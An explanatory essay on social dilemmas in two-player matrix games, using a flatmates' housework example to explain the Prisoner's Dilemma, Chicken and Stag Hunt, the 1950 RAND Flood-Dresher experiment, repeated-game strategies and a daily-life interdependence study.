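# Social dilemmas in two-player matrix games as models of everyday interaction

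## Payoff tables and the three basic social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each person does better individually by acting in a way that, if everyone does it, leaves them all worse off or puts a better joint outcome at risk. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give two modern examples in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. A farmer benefits from routinely giving antibiotics to the herd, but this adds to the antibiotic resistance that harms society. A user of a file-sharing network can download files without uploading any, but only as long as other people upload.

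Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists often model social dilemmas with a table in which two players each have two choices. For each of the four possible outcomes, the table gives a number for how well each player does. Researchers have applied the same few tables to soldiers in opposing trenches, pricing software and language models. A quarrel over housework can show how the tables work.

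### Two flatmates and a table

Ada and Ben share a flat. Every Saturday, Ada is supposed to clean the kitchen and Ben the bathroom. Each decides whether to clean or to go out, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a week in the dirty flat is worth 2 points to each of them, each clean room adds 2 points for each of them, and the effort of cleaning a room takes 3 points from the person who does it. If both clean, each gets 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. If only Ada cleans, she gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while Ben gets 2 + 2 = 4. If neither cleans, each gets 2.

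| Ada's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben cleans | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cleans** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ada does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These numbers are the players' payoffs. A game with simultaneous choices and a pair of payoffs in each cell is a matrix game. Game theorists call the choice that serves the joint outcome "cooperate" (here, cleaning) and the choice that serves or protects oneself "defect". Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate and P, the punishment, when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. For Ada and Ben, R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2.

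The payoff table keeps the incentives but leaves out other features of real housework. People clean well or badly, the work takes all morning, and Ada can hear whether Ben has got the bucket out. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists similar omissions: in real dilemmas, the choice stretches over time, cooperation comes in degrees, and each side has some information about what the other is starting to do.

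The two payoffs in each cell add up to 6, 5, 5 and 4. Because the total varies, the flatmates can gain or lose together, which makes this a general-sum game. In a zero-sum game, such as dividing the last of a pizza, whatever Ada gains Ben loses. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) distinguish both from games in which all players receive one common reward. Social dilemmas require interests that partly overlap and partly conflict, because players with a fixed total cannot do better jointly, and players with a common reward have no individual incentive to choose a worse joint outcome.

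If Ben cleans, Ada gets 3 by cleaning and 4 by going out. If Ben does not clean, she gets 1 by cleaning and 2 by going out. Going out is her best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant choice. The same holds for Ben. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know their own payoffs to reason this way, not what the other wants or whether the other is rational.

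So both go out, and each gets 2. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If only Ada switched to cleaning, her payoff would drop from 2 to 1. Yet each would have got 3 if both had cleaned. Mutual cleaning is therefore Pareto-better than mutual neglect, meaning better for at least one player and worse for none.

### The four conditions

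Plenty of tables contain no dilemma at all. Leibo and colleagues use a test that goes back to the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, under which a two-player table is a social dilemma if its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R, or P > S, or both

The first condition rules out cooperation that is not worth the effort. Suppose a clean room adds only 1 point for each flatmate instead of 2. Two clean rooms then add 2 points, but the work still takes away 3, so each flatmate ends up with 1 point if both clean and 2 if neither does.

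The second condition, R > S, rules out games in which a cooperator would rather the other person didn't help, as when two people cooking in a small kitchen would get in each other's way. Any table that meets the other three conditions also meets this one. If P > S, then R > P > S. If T > R, then the third condition gives 2R > T + S > R + S, so again R > S. Writers list it anyway, presumably because it makes the intended ranking clear.

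The third condition concerns taking turns. If T in the flatmates' table rises from 4 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, Ada and Ben can each average (7 + 1)/2 = 4 by cleaning on alternate weeks, which beats the 3 they get by always cleaning together. Even if each cleaned at random two weeks in three, the average would be about 3.33. Always cleaning together is then no longer the best they can do, so the label "both cooperate" is misleading. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, impose the condition to make sure that mutual cooperation yields the highest combined earnings. The condition matters most when the same two people meet repeatedly and can take turns.

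The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. T > R means that a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, a motive usually called greed. P > S means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive usually called fear. If neither holds, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. Both words are technical terms. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses them only for the differences T − R and P − S and makes no claim about feelings. Ben may skip cleaning the bathroom out of "greed" in this sense because he likes having his Saturdays free, and still be generous in other respects.

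### How one game turns into another

Ada and Ben's first table includes both motives, each worth 1 point, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of the social dilemmas. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices who each get a better deal by confessing. Small changes in what the flatmates care about turn it into a different game.

Suppose that when neither room gets cleaned the flat attracts mice, and that mice cost each flatmate 2 points. Only P changes, from 2 to 0. Adding 1 point to every cell makes the numbers easier to handle and affects no comparison between them, and the result is the standard table for Chicken:

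| Chicken | Ben cleans | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cleans** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Ada does not** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Greed remains (5 > 4), but fear is gone, because a player who expects the other to go out now does better by cleaning (2) than by living with mice (1). Neither choice is dominant. Ada wants to do the opposite of whatever Ben does, so in two equilibria one person cleans and the other does not. Each flatmate prefers the one in which the other cleans. In a third equilibrium, both decide by tossing a coin, so each averages 3 points and they get mice one week in four. The name Chicken comes from two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Some papers call the game the Volunteer's Dilemma or the snowdrift game.

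Now go back to the first table, without mice, and suppose instead that a completely clean flat lets them have friends over, which is worth 2 extra points to each. Only R changes, from 3 to 5. This is the standard Stag Hunt:

| Stag Hunt | Ben cleans | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cleans** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Ada does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can leave and catch a hare alone. If Ada expects Ben to clean, she gets 5 by cleaning too and only 4 by going out, so greed gives her no reason to go out. Fear still does, because if she expects him to go out, she would rather go out than scrub alone. The game has two equilibria, both cleaning and neither cleaning, and both players prefer the first.

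Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to clean. If Ada thinks Ben will clean with probability p, cleaning gives her 5p + 1(1 − p) on average and going out gives her 4p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/2, so cleaning is better for her only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to clean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who treats both of the other's choices as equally likely should defect when T + P > R + S. In the standard table both sums are 6, so such a player does equally well either way. If the dinner with friends were worth 1.5 points instead of 2, a flatmate with no idea what the other would do would go out.

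Some game theorists think the Stag Hunt is the better model of cooperation in general. According to the same encyclopedia, they object that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the "problem" of reaching it has no solution for rational players. That seems right for a game two people play once, but it is much less clear when they expect to meet again, because either can then respond next Saturday to the other's neglect today.

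A last change removes the dilemma altogether. Suppose both flatmates come to enjoy cleaning, so that it takes 1 point of effort instead of 3. Starting from the first table, R rises to 5 and S to 3, while T stays at 4 and P at 2. Each flatmate now does better by cleaning than by going out, whatever the other does (5 against 4, and 3 against 2). This removes both greed and fear, so both clean even if they think only of themselves. But both have to enjoy it. If only Ada does, she cleans regardless, and Ben still goes out because that gives him 4 points instead of 3. Together they get 3 + 4 = 7 points, when they would have got 5 + 3 = 8 if both had cleaned.

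Flatmates who dislike cleaning could also change the payoffs by agreement. Willis and colleagues study contracts in which each player gives a fixed share of their payoff to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Ada's cleaning lowers her payoff by 1 point and raises Ben's by 2. If each gives the other a third of their payoff, cleaning loses her two-thirds of a point from her own payoff and gains her two-thirds of a point from Ben's, so she breaks even. If each gives more than a third, cleaning becomes dominant for both. The threshold is also one-third in the standard Chicken and Stag Hunt tables. The contract requires a currency that both value equally and a way to enforce it, and in Chicken a player may have good reason to refuse. If Ben is sure that Ada will clean anyway, he expects 5 without the contract and 4 with it.

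### Two kinds of bad result

People who say that a social dilemma "ends badly" may mean either of two things, and the total payoffs for the three games show the difference.

| Joint payoff | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Chicken | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

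In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the flatmates get 2 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation benefits both and raises their joint payoff from 4 to 6. If only Ben defects, he gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, and Ada gets 1. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would raise the joint payoff from 5 to 6, but Ben would lose 1 while Ada gained 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not Pareto-better than Ben's free ride, and calling it an improvement means weighing Ada's gain against Ben's smaller loss.

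That step assumes more about the payoffs than the earlier arguments did. Dominance, equilibrium and Pareto comparisons only require the payoffs to rank the outcomes for each player. The joint payoff also assumes that a point is worth the same to Ada as to Ben. It is the usual measure of societal benefit in these games, but its use is disputable.

In Chicken, mutual defection leaves the pair 6 points below mutual cooperation, while a one-sided result leaves them only 1 point below. Even the flatmate who gives way gets 2 points, compared with 1 when there are mice, so both one-sided outcomes are Pareto-better than mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator also raises the total but drops from 2 points to 1. The trouble with Chicken is that both flatmates may hold out for the better role, and that a settled division of roles leaves one person cleaning every week.

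In the Stag Hunt, defecting alone benefits neither player. The flatmate who goes out gets 4 instead of the 5 they would have had by staying, and the one who cleans gets 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than any other outcome. The joint payoff drops from 10 to 5 if one player loses confidence and defects, and to 4 if both do.

In all three standard tables, each additional cooperator raises the players' total payoff. Willis and colleagues require this in their stricter definition of a social dilemma. They call the dilemma strict if defecting is also always better for the individual, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and partial if defecting is better only against some choices of the other player, as in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The four conditions do not guarantee that each additional cooperator raises the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the Stag Hunt with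 R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 3, which meets all four conditions. But two hare hunters have 6 points between them, and if one of them hunts the stag alone, the total falls to 3. This game is therefore not a social dilemma under the stricter definition.

Whether a game counts as a social dilemma also depends on how we judge its outcomes. Willis and colleagues note that if we follow the philosopher John Rawls and judge an outcome by how the worse-off player fares, Chicken still qualifies under their definition, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt do not. This is because, in the standard tables, when one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, the lower payoff rises from 1 to 2 in Chicken but falls from 2 to 1 in the other two games.

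### Points, money and preferences

In game theory, a payoff is meant to represent everything a player cares about. Ada's 3 points for a shared cleaning session already include the effort, the clean bathroom, her fondness for Ben and her dislike of feeling exploited. On this reading, kindness can't give Ada an extra reason to clean, because the payoffs already include it. If she is kind enough, the table is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

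Experimenters can pay people in money, or points that convert into money, but not in fondness. They call the result a Prisoner's Dilemma if the amounts are in the right order. The economist Jörgen Weibull objects to this usage. In *Testing game theory* (2000), he calls a set of rules together with its material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only once we add the players' preferences. He complains that experimenters specify the protocol with great care but usually just assume the preferences.

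His example is a bargaining experiment. One person proposes to split a sum either 50/50 or 90/10, and the other may reject the 90/10 split, in which case both get nothing. Game theory's predictions assumed, among other things, that the second person prefers a tenth of the money to nothing. Many people evidently do not, but researchers took their rejection of small shares as evidence against the predictions. If each player ranks the three possible outcomes without ties, the same protocol can correspond to 36 different games.

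The same applies when the flatmates' numbers are paid out in euros. A participant who cares about her partner's money as much as her own ranks the four outcomes by their totals: 6 if both cooperate, 5 for either one-sided result, and 4 if both defect. Cooperating is dominant for her, so it is not a mistake, and she is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the printed payoffs form one. With a simple learning program, by contrast, the designer decides which number it learns to maximise.

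Gächter and colleagues describe their payoffs as material and make no claim about how these relate to what participants value. Their three experiments, with 1,993 participants, used Prisoner's Dilemmas with no later round in which to reward or punish a partner. For the main studies, they built eight games that separately varied greed, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P), each as a percentage. Defecting paid more in every game, so these differences should not have mattered if people cared only about their own money. Yet in all three experiments, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation offered a larger gain over mutual defection. Greater greed reduced cooperation in the main study where each participant saw all eight games, but had no significant effect in the one where each saw a single game. Fear had no significant effect in either study. The result for fear fits a little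 awkwardly with the standard vocabulary, but it applies only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where greed is also present, and not to the Stag Hunt, where fear is present without greed.

Veszteg and Funaki (2018), in *Monetary payoffs and utility in laboratory experiments*, had people play simple two-person games for money and asked how satisfied they would be with each possible outcome. Most participants, 57%, tried to maximise their earnings and tended to see the games as the experimenters intended. Another 27% consistently saw them differently and acted accordingly, and practice did not fully remove the difference. Based on reported satisfaction, the game people perceived differed from the intended one in 40 to 80% of cases.

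Stated satisfaction is a rough measure of preferences, because someone who has just cooperated may report a warmer view of cooperation than they held a minute earlier. Inferring preferences from choices instead risks circular reasoning. If everyone who cooperates must by definition have been playing some other game, no behaviour could count against the theory. A table of money amounts does make testable predictions if we assume that people want only the money, but that assumption is false for many participants.

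## The 1950 RAND experiment and why the two-player table became the standard model

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the same matrix game 100 times. RAND had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. John Nash published his first paper on equilibrium that same month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people playing a general-sum game would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. They chose a table in which equilibrium play would earn both players much less than cooperation. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) explains that this made the game a hard test for the theory.

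### A hundred rounds for pennies

The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. They could communicate only through their choices. The payoffs, in cents, were:

| Alchian's payoff, Williams's payoff | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs are unequal, with mutual cooperation paying Williams twice as much as Alchian. If both defected in every round, which is the equilibrium, Alchian would finish with nothing and Williams with 50 cents. If both always cooperated, Alchian would get 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

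Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. The earnings and these counts together imply that both players cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18, and Williams alone defected in 8.

Compared with mutual cooperation in all 100 rounds, the rounds in which only Alchian defected gained him 9 cents and cost Williams 36. The rounds in which only Williams defected gained him 8 cents and cost Alchian 12. Mutual defection cost each of them another 7 cents. Together they earned $1.05, about midway between the 50 cents they would have earned by always defecting and the $1.50 they would have earned by always cooperating.

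In the RAND table, when Williams cooperates alone, the pair's total is zero, half a cent less than if both defect. The first Prisoner's Dilemma known to have been tested therefore fails the stricter definition of a social dilemma used by Willis and colleagues, which requires each additional cooperator to raise the total.

### What the players wrote

Both players kept a log of comments. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect. Williams saw the value of cooperating immediately, and after about ten rounds both were cooperating most of the time, though Alchian still defected from time to time. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Fairness vs. Goodness*, interprets the log as showing that Alchian thought a fair result would give them roughly equal totals. Alchian complained of Williams, "He won't share." Williams wanted steady mutual cooperation and punished Alchian's defections by defecting in the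 next round. He called Alchian a "shady character" and an "opportunist", and wrote, "I'll teach him the hard way."

Alchian could have achieved his goal. Four rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which Alchian defects alone give each player 3 cents. Over 100 rounds, both would have earned 60 cents if Williams had tolerated this pattern. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said they would have played exactly this way. Alchian defected alone 18 times, close to the 20 the pattern requires, but the other defections cost him 19 cents. He earned 10 cents less than he would have under constant mutual cooperation and 25 cents less than Williams.

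Williams could also have called his position fair, because each player would earn exactly 50 cents more if both always cooperated than if both always defected. The two men could agree that gains should be equal and still disagree about the baseline for measuring them.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would explain such games better. In *Some Experimental Games*, a report on six experiments, Flood (1958) proposed adding this principle to the theory so that it could predict exact payments in two-person bargains. One pair of players is weak evidence for any general principle, and Roth calls the experiment exploratory and preliminary. But he adds that later experimenters have often found the same pattern, in which players cooperate far more than the equilibrium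 predicts but far less than would be best for them.

### Nash's objection

In comments on a draft of the report, Nash argued that Flood and Dresher had tested one long game with many moves and couldn't treat it as 100 separate games. A strategy in a single round is a choice between cooperating and defecting, but a strategy in the long game specifies a choice for every possible history of play, and by round 3 there are already 16 of these. A player who cooperates may be trying to get the other player to cooperate in later rounds, so his choice does not show that he has overlooked the better payoff from defecting in the current round. To test behaviour in single rounds, Nash suggested rotating the players among different opponents and telling them nothing about the others' choices until the end.

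He nevertheless thought that the only exact equilibrium of the long game was for both players to defect throughout. Game theorists now call the argument for this conclusion backward induction, and *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard version. If both players know that round 100 is the last, both defect in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In round 99, each knows that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing and both defect again. The same argument applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

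The backward induction argument requires each player to be rational, to believe that the other is rational, to believe that the other believes this, and so on. Alchian and Williams seem to have followed only the last step or two of it. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian, who had worried about getting his final defection in before Williams did, defected in round 99, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men defected in round 100. (Wei Dai, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, reads the log as showing that Williams cooperated to the end.) Howard Raiffa became interested in the same game at around the same time and ran informal experiments. According to the encyclopedia, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts.

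Nash expected this. He described a strategy now known as grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it for 100 rounds of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), each gets 300 points. A player who departs from it can get at most 301, by defecting only in the last round. Nash called this pair of strategies "very nearly at equilibrium". Since nobody could really reason back through 100 rounds, he expected people to play roughly as if the end were unknown, with a few tests of the opponent along the way and some aggression near the end.

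Flood and Dresher printed the comments but did not change their interpretation. Nash seems to have been right about what the experiment tested, because the players' choices in one round clearly depended on earlier rounds. But the players also departed from the exact equilibrium of the long game, and to explain that Nash had to bring in the limits of human reasoning. His account fits the last 18 rounds well, but it does less to explain why two capable people failed to reach mutual cooperation in 40 of their 100 rounds. Nash himself found their inefficiency striking and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

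### When nobody knows which round is the last

Backward induction has nowhere to start if the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that Ben follows grim trigger. If Ada always cooperates, she gets R in this round, R in the next with probability δ, R in the one after that with probability δ², and so on. The sum is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

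If she defects now, she gets T once. Ben then defects in every later round, so her best reply is to defect as well, and she gets P each time. Her expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round as long as both players have cooperated so far.

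In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. Defecting gains Ada 1 point this round but loses her 1 point in every later round. When δ is 1/2, she can expect one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. When δ is 0.9, she can expect 30 points by cooperating and 22 by defecting. The same formula applies to an endless game in which players value each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before.

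For the RAND payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of 1/2 for Alchian and 2/3 for Williams. Williams started cooperating first, but in an open-ended version of the game he would have needed a higher probability of another round than Alchian to make cooperation worthwhile.

Experimenters use the formula to set up conditions in which theory makes opposite predictions. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment with R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, for which the threshold is 1/4. The chance of another round was 7/8 in one condition and 1/8 in the other, and the researchers expected participants to learn to cooperate in the first and defect in the second. But the formula only shows when the threat can sustain cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is.

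Grim trigger is also unforgiving with someone like Alchian, since a single defection would end cooperation for good. The best-known milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics to submit programs to a tournament in which they would play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against one another. Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, submitted tit-for-tat, which was the simplest entry and won. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) helped make Axelrod's tournaments widely known. Axelrod later used this kind of reciprocity to explain truces in the trenches of the First World War, and computer scientists have since studied whether programs can learn it by playing.

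In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation under the same condition as grim trigger, at least a 1/2 chance of another round. Its weakness is that if both players use it and one defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting alone. With the RAND payoffs, this would have averaged nothing per round for Alchian and half a cent for Williams, the same as mutual defection. Williams's habit of answering each defection with his own resembled tit-for-tat, and he might have earned more by not retaliating every time.

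How well a strategy does also depends on the strategies it plays against. In a 2004 tournament, the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that could recognise one another by their opening moves. Some then let other Southampton programs exploit them, and those programs took the top three places. In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) doubts that we can learn much about large societies from repeated play, because the solution depends on the same two actors meeting repeatedly in exactly the same game.

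### Tucker's prisoners

In May 1950, Albert Tucker, who supervised Nash's doctorate, gave a talk about the game to psychologists at Stanford and made up a story to go with it. Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook has a version with prison terms. The police hold two suspects separately. If neither confesses, each gets a year in prison. If both confess, each gets eight years. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets three months and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences each serve eight years instead of one.

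Hofstadter credits Tucker with naming the game in the first article about it. The encyclopedia now disputes this because Tucker's original handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma" and the earliest known use of "prisoner's dilemma" in print is in Luce and Raiffa's book. Tucker's circle already had the mathematics before the talk. Nash's 1950 dissertation includes a game with the same structure among its examples, but does not dwell on it. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether Flood and Dresher discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma by devising the payoffs or Tucker did by finding the story, and leaves the question open.

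The story spread widely, although none of those involved hurried to publicise the game. More than a thousand articles about it appeared in the 1960s and 1970s, and a Google Scholar search in 2025 returned 62,000 results. Amadae traces the game's use from nuclear strategy and arms control to market bargaining in the 1970s, and then to voting, vaccination, pollution and the case for having a government at all.

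The prisoners' situation also differs from Alchian and Williams's. The prisoners choose only once, so neither can punish or teach the other, and their sentences are symmetric, so they have no reason to argue over who gets more. Alchian and Williams wrote mostly about punishing and teaching each other, and about who should get more, in their logs.

### Why researchers kept the small table

Researchers preferred such a bare situation partly because it isolates a single conflict. Du and colleagues, in their review of multi-agent learning (the study of several programs learning alongside one another), follow Rapoport in defining a social dilemma by the tension between individual and collective rationality. In their football example, a player who earns a bonus for each goal may shoot when he should pass, but he still wants his team to win. If the opposing manager offers a much larger bonus to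 whoever scores the first own goal, each player can gain by scoring against his own team, even though this loses the match. Two people with two choices each are enough to produce that tension, without the other details of a football match.

Rapoport and his co-author Albert Chammah also used the condition that players cannot gain by taking turns, so the game does not include the separate problem of deciding whose turn it is.

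The RAND payoffs did not isolate the conflict so well because mutual cooperation paid the players unequally, so they had to settle how to divide the gains as well as whether to cooperate. A symmetric table avoids this problem by paying cooperators the same. However, Nash and three colleagues recommended unsymmetrical games after seeing players in their own bargaining experiments agree on equal splits in symmetric ones. They wanted there to be "no obviously fair method" of settling the matter. Alchian's behaviour suggests that players still care about fairness when payoffs are unequal, but may disagree about what is fair.

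A small table can also be solved exactly. Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes, while ten such players can produce 1,024, and Du and colleagues list this growth among the main difficulties of multi-agent learning. The exact solution predicted payoffs of 0 and 50 cents for Alchian and Williams, who earned 40 and 65. The prediction was poor, but it gave Flood and Dresher something definite to compare their results with. Roth sees this as a model of good experimental work, because the experiment tested a clear prediction on a difficult case and the mismatch suggested further experiments.

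The same four numbers can be given to students, economists or software, so their choices can be compared. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against a robot that they knew would follow grim trigger. They didn't have to guess what their opponent would do and had no human partner to be kind to, so the experiment could focus on how they weighed a gain now against losses later. The correct policy was to cooperate only when the chance of another round was above 0.5. Human opponents may pursue different goals even when they have the same payoffs. In the RAND experiment, Alchian was trying to even out the totals, while Williams was trying to enforce cooperation. A program built to maximise its own score would have had no reason to even out the totals, and would have tried to enforce cooperation only if that raised its score.

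Finally, small tables let researchers separate greed from fear, either by comparing the three social dilemmas or, as Gächter and colleagues did, by varying the payoffs within one. The RAND table gives both players both motives. Greed (T − R) was worth half a cent to Alchian and 1 cent to Williams, while fear (P − S) was worth 1 cent to Alchian and 1½ cents to Williams. Alchian defected mostly in rounds when Williams cooperated, which looks like greed in this technical sense, but in his comments he gave equality as his reason. The payoffs show how much a player gains by defecting, which may not be why he defects.

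### The players' concerns and the table

The RAND table includes the unequal payoffs, but it is less clear where a concern for fairness belongs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, suggests that a player who cares about fairness simply has different payoffs, and that we should analyse the game with those instead. This works for someone who dislikes earning less than the other player in any given round, but Alchian seems to have cared about the running totals. A round in which he alone defects is more unequal than mutual cooperation, since it puts him 2 cents ahead of Williams rather than half a cent behind. It makes the totals fairer only if Williams is already ahead, which the four cells of a single round don't show. A model of the whole 100-round game could include this, but its table would be much larger.

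Using retaliation to teach the other player also requires repeated rounds, as in Nash's version, where a strategy includes reactions to earlier moves. Even then, the players had only two moves with which to both earn money and send messages. Alchian's defection could mean "give me a larger share" or "I'm out for what I can get", and Williams took it as the second. Williams defected in return to restore cooperation, but Alchian saw a refusal to share. A sentence or two of conversation might have cleared this up, but the rules didn't allow it.

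Amadae's criticism goes further. She imagines prisoners who stay silent for different reasons. One is loyal, another asks what the two of them should do as a team, and a third would stay silent if he could be sure that his partner would too, which in effect makes his game a Stag Hunt. She writes that most game theorists accept only the reasoning of a prisoner who compares his own possible sentences and confesses. She objects that the analysis has no room for promises, or for caring about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Game theorists can answer part of this by changing the payoffs. For example, a loyal prisoner may value a short sentence less if he gets it by betraying his partner. That answer is weaker for promises, since someone who keeps a promise because it is a promise isn't necessarily ranking the outcomes at all.

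Limiting players to two choices also affects the result. The encyclopedia describes a version in which either player can walk away, leaving both with a payoff between P and R, such as 2.5 in the standard table. A player who expects the other to defect then does better by leaving (2.5) than by defecting (2), so defection is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

How well Alchian and Williams did also depends on the measure. Constant cooperation gave the highest possible joint payoff, $1.50. But Du and colleagues point out that designers may instead judge a group by its worst-off member, or consider inequality alongside the total. Alchian's pattern, in which he defects one round in five and Williams tolerates it, is better for the worst-off player, who gets 60 cents instead of 50, though the total falls to $1.20.

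Yudkowsky sides with Williams and suggests that the best solution would have been for Williams to secretly bribe Alchian. If they had cooperated in every round and Williams had then paid Alchian 25 cents, each would have ended up with 75 cents, more than either actually earned.

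## A week of ordinary interactions: how often daily life resembles a social dilemma

Alchian and Williams faced a Prisoner's Dilemma that Flood and Dresher had designed for them. Scholars argued for centuries about how often people face such situations in ordinary life, but they did not measure it. Thomas Hobbes pictured a "war of all against all", with conflicting interests and unequal power. Rousseau, whose story gave the Stag Hunt its name, saw more equality and more opportunities for mutual gain. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, asked 562 people in the Netherlands to report on their interactions with others for a week.

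### Taking a payoff table apart

The researchers took their questions from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book. Kelley and Thibaut started with a table of payoffs for two people with two choices each, and worked out how much of the variation in each person's payoffs comes from their own choice, the other's choice, and the combination of the two.

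In the flatmates' Prisoner's Dilemma, Ada averages 2 points if she cleans and 3 if she doesn't, so her own choice makes a difference of 1 point. She averages 3.5 if Ben cleans and 1.5 if he doesn't, so his choice makes a difference of 2 points. The combination of their choices has no further effect, because Ben's cleaning is worth 2 points to her whatever she does. In the Stag Hunt, Ada averages 3 points whether she cleans or not, while Ben's choice makes a difference of 3 points. The combination also matters in this game, because cleaning gains her a point if Ben cleans too and loses her a point if he doesn't. In Chicken, she loses by cleaning if Ben also cleans and gains if he doesn't.

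Kelley and Thibaut derived four dimensions from this arithmetic. One is mutual dependence, which is how much each person's outcome depends on what the other does. If neither flatmate minded the other's dirty room, they would be independent.

Conflict of interests is high when the best outcome for one person is the worst for the other. Psychologists measure it with an index that runs from −1 (complete conflict) to +1 (complete agreement). For symmetric payoff tables like the flatmates', the index equals the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four cells. It is −0.8 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.1 in both standard Chicken and standard Stag Hunt.

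Relative power is the difference in how much two people depend on each other. If Ada does not care whether Ben cleans, but Ben suffers when Ada leaves the kitchen dirty, she has more power over his outcome than he has over hers. The remaining dimension, coordination, concerns the part of the payoffs that comes from the combination of their choices. Earlier work suggested that people cannot tell situations apart on this dimension, so Columbus and colleagues left it out.

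### Seven prompts a day

The researchers ran two studies. In the couples study, 278 participants (139 romantic couples) reported on situations with their partner. In the individuals study, 284 participants reported on situations with anyone.

For seven days, participants received seven messages a day between 8 in the morning and 10 at night, each at a random time within a two-hour block. Each message linked to a short survey about their most recent situation with another person since the previous survey, however unimportant. The main advantage of this method, called experience sampling, is that people have little time to forget or embellish. Both members of a couple received their messages at the same moment and were told not to discuss their answers. Participants earned 50 cents per survey and a 20-euro bonus for completing at least three-quarters of them. They answered about 80% of the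 messages, which produced 6,766 reports on situations with a partner in the couples study and 7,248 on social situations in the individuals study.

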